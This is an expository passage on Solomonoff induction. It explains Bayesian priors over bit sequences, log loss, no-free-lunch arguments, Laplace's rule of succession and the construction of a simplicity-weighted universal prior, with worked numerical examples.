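# Does a simplicity-weighted universal prior let a learning agent predict from past observations?

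## Background on sequences, priors and programs

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of computer programs. An agent using the method starts from a universal prior, which assigns higher probabilities to sequences that short programs produce, and then updates on its observations by the ordinary rules of probability. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that the method essentially solves the problem of induction, the philosophical question of what justifies reasoning from past cases to future ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is sceptical of how much it achieves, partly because no computer can carry it out.

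The universal prior comes from the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009). *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (Grace Solomonoff, 2026) dates his invention of algorithmic probability, the theory behind the prior, to 1960. His longer 1964 paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposes several models of prediction. One of them sets the prior probability of a sequence by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. Marcus Hutter began his research in the area in 2000, according to his website, *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) describes AIXI, an agent that uses a universal prior both to predict and to choose actions.

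### Ten 1s in a row

Suppose an agent watches a stream of bits. The first ten are all 1s, and the agent must give a probability that the next bit is also 1.

The ten bits could have come from a device that prints 1 forever, or from one that alternates ten 1s with ten 0s. A fair coin would also produce them about once in 1,024 tries. The probability that the next bit is 1 is 1 for the constant device, 0 for the alternating device and 1/2 for the coin. So the agent's forecast has to depend on its prior, which is how probable it considered each source before seeing any bits.

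Formally, a prior over binary sequences is a function P that assigns a probability to every finite string of 0s and 1s. P(x) is the probability that the stream begins with x. The function has to meet two conditions. The empty string has probability 1, since every stream begins with nothing, and the probability of a string equals the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit extensions:

P(x) = P(x0) + P(x1)

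A prior divides probability among binary sequences, much as a litre of water divides as it runs down a tree of pipes that forks at every bit. The prior fixes how the water splits at each fork, and none leaks away.

After the agent has seen x, only the water that passed through x still matters. The probability of a 1 is the share of that water which goes on to x1:

P(1 | x) = P(x1) / P(x)

Taking this ratio is called conditioning, and the result is the predictive probability. After ten 1s, the agent divides the prior probability of eleven 1s by the prior probability of ten. The forecast depends only on the prior and the observed bits, so choosing a prior over whole sequences fixes the forecast after every past that has positive prior probability. Under the uniform prior, every string of t bits has probability 2⁻ᵗ, so the ratio is 2⁻¹¹ / 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/2. It would also be 1/2 after any other string,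 so an agent with this prior never learns from its observations.

Conversely, the product of the predictive probabilities that an agent gave to each bit as it came is P(x), the prior probability of the whole string. As Sterkenburg notes, a prior over sequences and a rule for forecasting one bit at a time are therefore equivalent, so long as no string that might come up has probability zero.

Such an agent counts as learning if its predictive probabilities change with the past and approach those of the process that generates the data. Sterkenburg makes the second condition precise. If the process has probabilities μ, the agent's forecasts must converge to μ's forecasts with μ-probability 1 as the sequence grows. The phrase "with μ-probability 1" allows the agent to fail on sequences that are possible but have probability 0, such as a fair coin landing on 1 forever. When the process is deterministic,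 the agent's probability for the bit that actually comes next must tend to 1.

To predict from past observations, an agent's forecasts must be accurate and must also depend on those observations. An agent that always forecasts 1/2 gives the correct probabilities for a fair coin, but it would forecast 1/2 for any other source too. An agent that always assigns a high probability to a repeat of the last bit responds to the past, but its probabilities for a fair coin will always be wrong.

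### Hypotheses and how their weights change

It is hard to write down a probability for every string directly, so people usually start from hypotheses. A hypothesis here is a rule that assigns probabilities to sequences, and it need not describe any mechanism. Rathmanner and Hutter give two examples at opposite extremes. The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2 regardless of earlier flips. The hypothesis that a deck of cards is in a known order gives probability 1 to one particular card at each draw, depending on the cards already drawn.

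The agent gives each hypothesis a weight, which is the agent's degree of belief in that hypothesis before seeing data. Its prior is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign, called a mixture.

Take an agent with only two hypotheses about the stream of bits. It gives weight 0.99 to a fair coin and weight 0.01 to a source that always prints 1. Before any data, its probability for a 1 is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505. Now a 1 arrives. Bayes' rule tells the agent to multiply each weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observation, then divide by the total so that the weights again sum to one:

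- fair coin: 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and 0.495 / 0.505 ≈ 0.980
- always 1: 0.01 × 1 = 0.010, and 0.010 / 0.505 ≈ 0.020

The weight on the hypothesis that the source always prints 1 has roughly doubled. It nearly doubles again with each of the next few bits, then grows more slowly as it approaches its maximum of 1.

| 1s seen so far | Weight on "always 1" | Predictive probability of another 1 |
|---|---|---|
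| 0 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.510 |
| 5 | 0.244 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.912 | 0.956 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |

After ten 1s, this agent puts the probability of an eleventh at about 0.956. Conditioning the mixture directly, by dividing P(eleven 1s), about 0.01048, by P(ten 1s), about 0.01097, gives the same figure. Updating the weights is a convenient way to keep track of this ratio.

Rathmanner and Hutter consider an agent that has seen ten black balls drawn from an urn. They point out that it can be described as having updated its beliefs after ten observations or, equivalently, as starting a new experiment with a prior that favours black balls.

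If the eleventh bit is 0, the weight of the hypothesis "always 1" drops to zero and stays there, because that hypothesis gave the bit probability zero. All the weight goes back to the fair coin, and the agent forecasts 1/2 from then on. This is sensible if the source is a fair coin. If the source instead prints 1 nine times out of ten, a 0 will eventually appear and the agent will forecast 1/2 permanently, although the correct forecast is 0.9. More data cannot help, because neither of the agent's hypotheses describes the source, and Bayes' rule only moves weight among the hypotheses the agent began with.

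### Scoring forecasts

Comparing predictors requires a measure of how bad a forecast was. The measure that fits best with conditioning is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, measured in bits. A forecast of 1/2 has a loss of one bit whichever outcome occurs. After its ten 1s, the two-hypothesis agent has a loss of only 0.065 bits if another 1 comes, and about 4.5 bits if a 0 comes instead. The loss is zero if the predictor gave probability 1 to what happened and infinite if it gave probability zero, which is a good reason not to rule any outcome out.

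The predictive probabilities along a string x multiply to P(x), the prior probability of the whole string. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the log losses along the string add up to −log₂ P(x). P(x) alone therefore determines the predictor's total log loss on x, and so how well the prior did on that data.

Regret is the total log loss of one predictor minus that of another on the same data. On the ten 1s, the rule "always 1" loses 0 bits and the fair-coin rule loses 10. The two-hypothesis agent loses about 6.5 bits, most of them early on. It loses 0.99 bits on the first 1 and only 0.12 on the tenth. Its regret is about 6.5 bits relative to "always 1" and about −3.5 bits relative to the fair coin, where the minus sign means the agent did better.

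Regret has an advantage over the definition of learning given above because it makes sense without reference to a process that generates the data. It measures how many more bits a predictor lost than its rival did on the sequence that came up. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes no assumption about how the data is generated and allows an adversary to pick the sequence. However, low regret only means that the predictor did nearly as well as its rival, so if the rival predicted badly, the predictor may have too.

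### Programs and their length

The two-hypothesis agent failed on the biased source because its list of hypotheses was too short. One could add hypotheses for a source that prints 1 nine times in ten, a source that alternates, a source that copies the digits of π, and so on, with no obvious place to stop. Solomonoff instead used computer programs to define the list, which requires exact definitions of a program and its length.

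Alan Turing described the Turing machine in 1936. It is an idealised computer with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes symbols on the tape, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head does next. A machine with a given table performs one task. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate any other if its input begins with a description of that machine. An ordinary computer running an interpreter for a programming language does much the same.

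The description has to mark its own end so that the universal machine can separate it from the rest of the program. Ebtekar and colleagues mention a simple code that does this. It numbers all the machines and writes each number in binary, preceded by one 0 fewer than the number has binary digits. Machine 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 00101. The universal machine counts two 0s before the first 1, so it reads two more digits after that 1 and treats everything after them as input for machine 5. Imitating machine 5 therefore adds five bits to the front of the program, however long the program is.

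Monotone machines, which write their output from left to right and never erase a bit, are convenient for sequence prediction. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares the output to a history that a program generates frame by frame without altering earlier frames. A finite program can describe an endless sequence, for instance by repeating a loop forever. A program can also stop producing output after a few bits, and Turing proved that no general procedure can determine in advance which programs will run forever. Programs can also represent chance hypotheses if the machine receives coin flips as additional input, which a deterministic program can use to simulate a biased coin or any other random process that a computer can simulate.

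The length of a program is the number of bits in it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine U, the reference machine, print x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The measure is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who published it in 1965. Solomonoff had found it earlier, and Gregory Chaitin found it independently a few years later.

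Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate complexity with two numbers, each a thousand digits long. One consists entirely of 9s, so its complexity is small, because a one-line loop can print "9" a thousand times. The other is random, and the only program one can expect to find for it contains all the digits and an instruction to print them. A thousand decimal digits take about 3,300 bits to write down, so its complexity is near that figure. One can't always tell which kind a string is by looking at it. The digits of π look as disorderly as random ones, but a short program can compute as many of them as one likes.

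Few strings have a much shorter description, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and far fewer programs that are substantially shorter than n bits. By this count, fewer than one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

A string of ten 1s is too short to show this. The instruction to repeat something may take more than ten bits by itself, and a program that lists the bits would then be just as short. For a million 1s, the program needs about 20 bits for the count plus a fixed number for the loop, while a patternless string of the same length needs close to a million bits.

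All these lengths depend on the reference machine. Solomonoff ran into this problem before he had his theory, when he was trying to work out the smallest number of bits needed to store a body of data. Grace Solomonoff recounts that he found any data could fit into a single bit, given a suitable definition.

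## Checking whether a prior learns, and why the uniform prior does not

A prior fixes every forecast in advance, so one can check without running the agent whether its forecasts will depend on its observations. The check compares the predictive probability of a 1 after two different pasts of the same length. For the agent that divides its belief between a fair coin and a source that always prints 1, this probability is 0.956 after ten 1s and 0.5 after nine 1s and a 0, so its observations do affect its forecasts.

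The pasts should have the same length because a forecast can change with time alone. Suppose an agent is certain that every odd-numbered bit comes from a fair coin and every even-numbered bit from a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten. Its forecast alternates between 0.5 and 0.9 whatever the bits turn out to be. If all pasts of the same length give the same forecast, the agent treats the bits as independent, so it cannot use earlier bits to predict later ones.

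A difference between the two forecasts is necessary for learning but does not guarantee it. An agent that grew more confident of a 0 with every 1 it saw would pass the test, but its forecasts would get steadily worse on a stream of 1s.

### The uniform prior

The uniform prior fails the test. Adding a bit to a string halves its probability, whether that bit is 0 or 1, so the prior always gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1, regardless of the bits observed so far.

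An agent with a uniform prior does update its beliefs. There are 1,048,576 sequences of 20 bits, and observing ten 1s at the start rules out all but 1,024 of them. Each remaining sequence, including the sequence of twenty 1s, becomes 1,024 times as probable as before. Exactly half of the remaining sequences continue with a 0, so the agent still assigns a probability of one half to the next bit being 0.

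An agent certain that a fair coin produces the data would also have the uniform prior, since a fair coin gives every string of t bits probability 2^(-t). Someone who chose this prior to express complete ignorance about the source would therefore make the same forecasts as someone certain that the source was a fair coin. After a million 1s in a row, they would still forecast 1/2 for the next bit, and their total log loss would be a million bits.

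Rathmanner and Hutter describe an everyday case of the same problem. A watch reads 1 pm. It may be 1 pm and the watch is right, or 3 pm and the watch is two hours slow, or 10 am and a friend has set the watch forward as a joke. If the owner considered every combination of time and error equally probable, they could learn nothing about the time from the reading. To learn from it, they must already think large errors are less likely than small ones.

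### Functions on 19 points

The same counting applies to learning a function from examples. The results are called no-free-lunch theorems, and their modern form goes back to a theorem David Wolpert published in 1996. Ebtekar and colleagues give a simple version for functions with finitely many inputs and outputs.

Their example has 19 inputs and 19 possible outputs, both numbered 0 to 18. A learner sees that an unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict its output for 0. The outputs for the other 16 inputs could be anything, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three examples. Fixing the output for 0 leaves 15 outputs free, so 19¹⁵ of these functions, about 15 quintillion, give each of the 19 possible answers. A learner with a uniform prior over functions therefore gives each answer a probability of 1/19, just as it did before seeing any examples.

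Most people would guess 0, because the function f(x) = x fits the examples. But so does this one, if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19:

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The product is zero at all three examples, so g agrees with f there, but g(0) is 9. Ebtekar and colleagues ask why f should be the better guess.

A standard answer from statistical learning theory is to choose from a small class of functions, because a learner with many functions to choose from may find one that fits by accident. But class size cannot decide between f and g. Here there are 361 straight lines, including f, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, but there are also 361 cubics that begin with x³ − 4x², including g. Preferring polynomials of low degree would decide between them, but it does badly on other functions that people find simple, such as rounding a number down to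 a multiple of ten.

Testing guesses on new data does not help either. Suppose the learner randomly picks a function that fits the three examples and checks it on four more inputs. The function has a 1 in 130,321 chance of passing. If the learner keeps picking until one passes, that function is right on seven inputs, but its outputs for the remaining 12 are as random as before. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that frequentist statisticians, who test hypotheses without giving them prior probabilities, also need some reason to try certain hypotheses first.

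Rathmanner and Hutter call it absurd to assume that all data sets are equally likely in the real world, which they consider highly structured. After seeing only black ravens, they argue, nobody thinks the next raven is as likely to be white or red as black. Their objection is a good reason not to use a uniform prior, but it does not affect the counting. It also supports Ebtekar and colleagues' conclusion that a learner has to assume something about the data before seeing them.

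### Whether earlier problems help

Ebtekar and colleagues show that trying to learn that assumption from experience leads to the same difficulty. A learner might, for example, expect a simple function in the next problem because simple functions fitted the last hundred. Suppose, generously, that the learner faces a series of problems and finds out the entire correct function after each one. There are 19¹⁹ functions from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, roughly 2 × 10²⁴, so one can number them all. The series is then itself a function, which maps each problem's position to the number of its correct function. Learning from earlier problems means predicting an unseen value of this larger function, and the same counting applies to it.

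After a hundred problems whose answer was f(x) = x, a learner with a uniform prior over series would still consider all 2 × 10²⁴ functions equally likely for the next problem. So past success alone cannot justify a preference for simple functions. To infer future success from past success, the learner must also prefer series of problems that continue as they began. David Hume made a similar objection to inductive reasoning in the eighteenth century.

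Ebtekar and colleagues then use a toy model to examine whether evolution could do better. In an infinite population of creatures, each creature's genes make it compute a fixed function on the 19 inputs. Every day, all the creatures receive the same input, and a creature survives only if its output equals that input. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. The survivors are all right about those three numbers, and Ebtekar and colleagues ask how many of them will survive a new input on the fourth day.

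If the original population contained all functions in equal proportions, 1 in 19 will survive, which is no better than chance. This model is equivalent to the uniform prior, with the population replacing the probabilities and natural selection replacing Bayes' rule. Selection removes the creatures that were wrong, but their mistakes are unrelated to how the survivors will do on new inputs.

A small initial bias changes the result. Suppose that 1% of the creatures compute f(x) = x and the rest are spread evenly over all functions. Only 1 in 6,859 of the rest survives the first three days, so the 1% grows to nearly 99% of the population, and almost all the remaining creatures survive the fourth day. Even if only one creature in a million had started with the right function, such creatures would outnumber the others by 47 to 1 after six days. Selection can greatly strengthen an existing bias,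 but it cannot create one. Ebtekar and colleagues themselves propose favouring functions that the learner can easily access.

### What the prior is uniform over

Treating all possibilities equally does not always prevent learning. It depends on which possibilities the agent treats equally.

Suppose the agent believes that the bits come from a coin with some fixed probability θ of landing on 1, which is the coin's bias. The agent does not know θ and spreads its belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1. A coin with bias θ produces a particular string with k 1s and n − k 0s with probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Averaging this over all values of θ gives the prior probability of the string:

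P(x) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

Adding another 1 to the string raises both k and n by one. Dividing the new probability by the old one leaves

P(1 | x) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived. It gives 11/12 after ten 1s and 1/2 after five 1s and five 0s, so this prior passes the test. If the source is a coin with a fixed bias, the forecasts approach that bias as observations accumulate.

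Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Taking the Earth to be 5,000 years old, or 1,826,213 sunrises, he calculated a probability of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun would not rise the next day. Critics ridiculed this, and one pointed out that the rule gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of living another year and an eighty-year-old an 81/82 chance. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that Laplace had limited the rule to someone who knew nothing else about the sun, and that surviving successive years is not a series of independent trials with a fixed probability.

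The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same choice in a more general form. He devoted most of his working time from 1942 until his death in 1970 to inductive logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. One of his measures gives equal probability to every complete description of the world, which lists the properties of each individual. The other gives equal probability to every structure, which records only how many individuals have each property, and then divides that probability equally among the descriptions with that structure. For a world of four bits, a complete description is a string and a structure is a number of 1s:

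| Number of 1s | Number of strings | Probability of each string, equal over descriptions | Probability of each string, equal over structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

The measure that is equal over descriptions is the uniform prior, under which the next symbol is 1 with probability 1/2 after any past. Under the measure that is equal over structures, the string 1111 has probability 1/5 and the string 1110 has 1/20. After three 1s, another 1 is therefore four times as probable as a 0, so its probability is 4/5. Laplace's rule gives the same number, (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), because a uniform prior over the bias makes every number of 1s equally probable. Carnap preferred the measure over structures because it allows learning from experience.

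Even for a coin, it is not obvious which quantity the prior should be uniform over. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, points out that a prior that is uniform over the bias is not uniform over its square root. The square root might be the natural quantity if the source printed 1 only when two independent switches, with the same probability of being on, were both on. In Hutter's other example, someone who records only whether an object is black has one unknown proportion, while someone who records whether it is black, white or coloured has three that add up to one. A uniform prior over those three proportions does not give a uniform prior over the proportion of black objects.

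These choices lead to different forecasts. The last row of the table adds an agent that knows exactly ten of the twenty bits will be 1s and considers every such arrangement equally likely.

| What the prior is uniform over | Forecast of a 1 before any data | After ten 1s | After five 1s and five 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The bias of a coin | 1/2 | 11/12 | 1/2 |
| The square root of the bias | 1/3 | 21/23 | 11/23 |
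| Proportions of three colours, where 1 means black | 1/3 | 11/13 | 6/13 |
| Sequences of twenty bits with exactly ten 1s | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The principle of indifference is to give possibilities equal probabilities when one has no reason to prefer any of them. Every row of the table follows this principle, yet the forecasts after ten 1s range from 0 to 11/12. Statisticians have looked for priors that do not depend on how one describes the problem. Harold Jeffreys found one for the coin that gives the same forecasts whether one works with the bias or its square root. Hutter shows that consistency is harder to get when categories are merged or split. Only one prior in the standard family treats all categories alike under every grouping, and it makes another 1 certain after a single 1. Hutter considers that unacceptably overconfident.

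### Generalisations with probability zero

Laplace's rule has another defect, which appears when one asks about the entire future instead of the next bit. Under the uniform prior over the bias, a string of n 1s has probability 1/(n + 1). After n 1s, the probability that the next k bits are all 1 is therefore

P(k more 1s | n 1s) = (n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

After ten 1s, the probability of ten more is 11/21, or about 52%. The probability of a hundred more is about 10%, and of a million more about 1 in 90,000. The probability of k more falls towards zero as k grows, so "all future bits are 1" has probability exactly zero, even after a billion 1s.

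The uniform prior causes this because it spreads belief evenly over all biases from 0 to 1, which gives each exact value probability zero. The claim that every bit will be 1 amounts to a bias of exactly 1, so it starts with probability zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it.

Hutter counts this zero probability as a failure because scientists do come to believe generalisations such as "all ravens are black". Assigning probability zero also amounts to being certain that there is an exception. Assuming a finite number of ravens, as the philosopher Patrick Maher proposed, does not help much. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a million ravens, of which someone has observed a thousand, all black. The probability that the rest are black too is 1,001 / 1,000,001, or about 0.1%. To reach 50%, the observer would have to see about half of all the ravens.

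One could settle for approximate generalisations instead of exact ones. After a thousand black ravens, the same prior gives a probability of over 99.99% that at least 99% of ravens are black. Hutter calls this "not unreasonable" but unattractive. Rathmanner and Hutter add that one would then have to forbid assigning probabilities to statements such as "all ravens are black", or treat them as meaningless.

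Hutter's preferred solution is to give the exact generalisation a positive prior probability. Suppose the agent puts half its belief on a bias of exactly 1 and spreads the other half evenly over all biases. After n 1s, its probability that every future bit will be 1 is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten and about 99% after a hundred. Its probability that the next bit is 0 also falls much faster than under Laplace's rule, and after ten 1s it is 1/144 rather than 1/12. If a 0 does appear, the agent abandons the generalisation and follows Laplace's rule from then on.

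This matters less if the agent only has to forecast the next bit. Laplace's rule does that fairly well even on an endless stream of 1s. Its total log loss after n 1s is log₂(n + 1), or about 20 bits after a million. That total keeps growing, while the total for the agent that gave the generalisation probability 1/2 never exceeds one bit. Laplace's rule also gives the wrong answer to a question about the whole future, however much data it has.

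The repair raises the question of which other values should get special treatment. Biases of 0 and 1/2 seem as reasonable as a bias of 1, and for a die one would add 1/6. No prior can give a positive probability to every number between 0 and 1, because there are too many of them. Hutter includes every value that a program can compute, which is how the universal prior can confirm generalisations.

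### What no prior can change

The counting argument behind the no-free-lunch theorems still applies with a better prior. Among all binary sequences of a given length that share the same past, half continue with a 0 and half with a 1. Every method of guessing the next bit is therefore right exactly half the time, averaged over all sequences of that length.

With log loss, the uniform prior has the lowest average loss over all strings of n bits. It loses exactly n bits on each string, and every other prior loses more than n bits on average. Laplace's rule, for example, loses about 10.75 bits on average over the 1,024 strings of ten bits. It loses only 3.5 bits on a string of ten 1s, but 11.4 bits on any string with five 1s and five 0s. It does better than the uniform prior on 112 of the strings and worse on the other 912.

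A similar limit applies to how many strings have short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1 programs at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 512 has such a program. Fewer than one in 500,000 has a program at least twenty bits shorter. A different reference machine would change which strings have short programs, but it could not raise these limits.

A prior can favour some strings only by giving less probability to others. To save ten bits of log loss compared with the uniform prior, a predictor must give a string 1,024 times the probability that the uniform prior gives it. The probabilities of all strings of n bits add up to at most one, so the predictor can do this for at most one in 1,024 of those strings.

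Anyone who adopts a prior that learns is therefore assuming that their data are not typical of the uniform distribution. Nearly all strings have no pattern that a short program could exploit, so the assumption holds only if the world tends to produce the rare strings that do. The uniform prior cannot be evidence against this assumption, because an agent that uses it would never notice a pattern even if there were one.

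The bet also risks little. On ten-bit strings, Laplace's rule never loses more than 1.5 bits compared with the uniform prior, and it can gain 6.5. An agent can limit the loss further by putting half its belief on the uniform prior and half on any other prior. This mixture gives every string at least half its uniform probability, so it never loses more than one bit compared with the uniform prior, however long the string.

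How much the agent can gain depends on which patterns its prior favours. The string 0101010101 is as orderly as a string of ten 1s, but Laplace's rule loses 11.4 bits on it, because the rule uses only the counts of 1s and 0s, which are equal here, and ignores their order. After a thousand alternating bits, it would still assign probability 1/2 to the next bit being 1.

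## Building a prior that favours short programs

To notice the alternation in 0101010101, an agent needs a hypothesis that describes it, which Laplace's rule lacks. A mixture can take in as many hypotheses as its builder likes, even infinitely many, provided that one can number them. Constructing one takes four steps:

1. Choose a class of hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, each of which assigns a probability to every string.
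2. Give each hypothesis νᵢ a weight wᵢ greater than zero, so that all the weights together add up to at most one.
3. Multiply each hypothesis's probability for a string by its weight, and add the results: P(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …
4. Condition on the data: P(1 | x) = P(x1) / P(x).

Steps 3 and 4 are arithmetic, so the builder chooses only the hypothesis class and the weights. Every weight must be positive because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero. Hutter links this requirement to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, and the preference for simple hypotheses to Occam's razor.

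### Why the weights cannot all be equal

Hypotheses can all have equal weight only if the list is finite. Three hypotheses could each have weight 1/3, but if infinitely many had the same positive weight w, any group of more than 1/w of them would total more than one. If every weight were zero, every string would have probability zero.

The same reasoning applies to unequal weights. At most ten hypotheses can have a weight of 1/10 or more, and at most a thousand can have 1/1,000 or more. So the weights must fall towards zero along the list, whatever its order.

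The builder can still choose how fast the weights fall. Weights that start at 1/2 and halve at each step add up to one, but machine 1,000 gets only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Weights proportional to 1/n fall too slowly, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The code that numbers machines in binary, with 0s in front to mark the length, gives weights that fall at a rate between these two. It uses one bit for machine 1, three bits each for machines 2 and 3, and five bits each for machines 4 to 7. If a machine with a code of L bits gets weight 2⁻ᴸ, machine 1 gets 1/2, the next two share 1/4, the next four share 1/8, and the total is exactly one. Machine 1,000 has a code of 19 bits, so its weight is 2⁻¹⁹.

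Any code whose codewords mark their own ends gives valid weights in this way. Suppose someone generates bits by flipping a fair coin. The flips start with a particular codeword of L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a series of flips can start with at most one of them. The probabilities therefore total at most one, a result called Kraft's inequality.

The standard universal prior gives hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν on the reference machine, counting only programs that mark their own end. Hutter shows that for most n, hypothesis number n has a weight of 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. But the weights do not fall smoothly. Hypothesis number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has a far larger weight than its neighbours, because a few bits are enough to describe its number.

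Any prior over an infinite class of programs must favour short ones to some extent. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so the prior must eventually give long programs little weight. But it can still put half its total weight on one particular thousand-bit program, so this argument alone does not justify the weights 2^(−K).

### A mixture of three hypotheses

A small example shows what the weights do. The agent considers three hypotheses about its stream of bits:

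- A fair coin produces the bits. This has weight 1/2.
- Every bit is 1. This has weight 1/16.
- The first ten bits are 1s and all later bits are 0s. This has weight 2⁻¹⁴, or 1/16,384.

These are the weights for codes of 1, 4 and 14 bits. They add up to about 0.563. The total need not be one, because conditioning divides by it. The remaining weight can go to other hypotheses.

Multiplying every weight by 16,384 makes the sums easier. The fair coin then has weight 8,192, "all 1s" has 1,024 and "ten 1s, then 0s" has 1, for a total of 9,217. Before any data, the fair coin assigns probability 1/2 to a 1, and the other two assign it probability 1. The predictive probability of a 1 is therefore (8,192 × 1/2 + 1,024 + 1) / 9,217, or about 0.556.

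Now ten 1s arrive. The fair coin gave them a probability of 1/1,024, so its 8,192 shrinks to 8. The other two hypotheses predicted every bit correctly and keep their 1,024 and 1. The new total is 1,033, and the posterior weights are:

- fair coin: 8 / 1,033 ≈ 0.0077
- all 1s: 1,024 / 1,033 ≈ 0.9913
- ten 1s, then 0s: 1 / 1,033 ≈ 0.0010

For the eleventh bit, the fair coin contributes 4 of its 8 units of weight to a 1, "all 1s" contributes all 1,024 of its units, and "ten 1s, then 0s" contributes none. The predictive probability of another 1 is therefore 1,028 / 1,033, or about 0.995.

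| Bits seen | Fair coin | All 1s | Ten 1s, then 0s | Forecast of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8888 | 0.1111 | 0.0001 | 0.556 |
| One 1 | 0.7998 | 0.2000 | 0.0002 | 0.600 |
| Five 1s | 0.1998 | 0.7994 | 0.0008 | 0.900 |
| Ten 1s | 0.0077 | 0.9913 | 0.0010 | 0.995 |
| Ten 1s and one 0 | 0.8000 | 0 | 0.2000 | 0.400 |
| Ten 1s and ten 0s | 0.0078 | 0 | 0.9922 | 0.004 |

The first ten bits are evidence against the fair coin, but they fit "all 1s" and "ten 1s, then 0s" equally well. The ratio between those two stays at its initial 1,024 to 1, so the choice between them depends only on the prior, and swapping their weights would reverse the forecast. A low weight does not rule a hypothesis out. A single 0 in eleventh place raises the probability of "ten 1s, then 0s" from 0.001 to 0.2, and nine more 0s raise it above 0.99.

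Anyone who has already seen ten 1s and a 0 could invent the theory "ten 1s, then 0s" to fit them. This is an example of what philosophers call the problem of old evidence, the problem of whether a fact can support a theory that someone devised after learning it. Hutter's example is the movement of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew about well before Einstein explained it with general relativity. He answers that under the universal prior, a theory's weight depends on its complexity and not on when anyone thought of it. A theory made to fit the evidence has to contain that evidence, so it is long and has a low weight. This removes the need to guess what someone would have believed before seeing the data, but it requires a way to compare the lengths of theories.

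### Feeding coin flips to a machine

Solomonoff's prior can also be defined without weights. The reference machine is a universal monotone machine, and a fair coin flip determines each bit of its input. The prior probability of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

A toy machine shows how random input can produce orderly output. It is not universal, and it follows four rules:

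- If the input begins with 0, copy the rest of the input to the output.
- If the input begins with 1000, print 1s forever.
- If the input begins with fourteen 1s, print ten 1s and then 0s forever.
- On any other input, print nothing.

When the input is coin flips, the machine copies random bits with probability 1/2, so its output is a series of fair coin flips. It prints endless 1s with probability 1/16, and ten 1s followed by 0s with probability 2⁻¹⁴. These are the example's three hypotheses with their original weights, so the machine's output has the same probabilities as their mixture.

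Three inputs make this machine print ten 1s: a 0 followed by ten 1s (11 bits), 1000 (4 bits), and fourteen 1s (14 bits). Each input of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability that the output begins with ten 1s is 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻⁴ + 2⁻¹⁴ = 1,033 / 16,384, or about 6.3%. The disorderly string 0110100010 can come only from copying, which takes an 11-bit input, so its probability is 2⁻¹¹, about 1/129 as large.

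Short programs get more weight because many long inputs begin with the same short program. Of the 16,384 possible 14-bit inputs, 1,024 begin with 1000, and the machine prints endless 1s on all of them, whatever the last ten bits are. Only one of the 16,384 consists of fourteen 1s. In general, a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of all longer inputs begin with a given program of L bits.

The same calculation gives the formula for M:

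M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the minimal programs p for x

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* describes a minimal program as the input to the left of the reading head when the machine writes the last bit of x. Leaving out the unread bits avoids counting the same program twice.

The universal probability M(x) is at least 2^(−L), where L is the length of the shortest program for x, because M(x) includes that program's weight. *Realism about the external world* (2026) compares this with a fair coin, which gives x a probability of 2^(−n), where n is the length of x. If a program of 100 bits prints endless 1s, a string of a million 1s has a universal probability of at least 2^(−100), compared with 2^(−1,000,000) for the coin.

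Hutter points out that the no-free-lunch theorems and Solomonoff's approach both start from a uniform distribution. The theorems apply it to the data, while Solomonoff applies it to programs, which a universal machine then turns into data. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* makes the corresponding assumption that a program computes our world and that every possible code for it is equally likely. This is still an assumption, but it leaves much more hope for prediction than assuming that all histories are equally likely.

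### How the two definitions fit together

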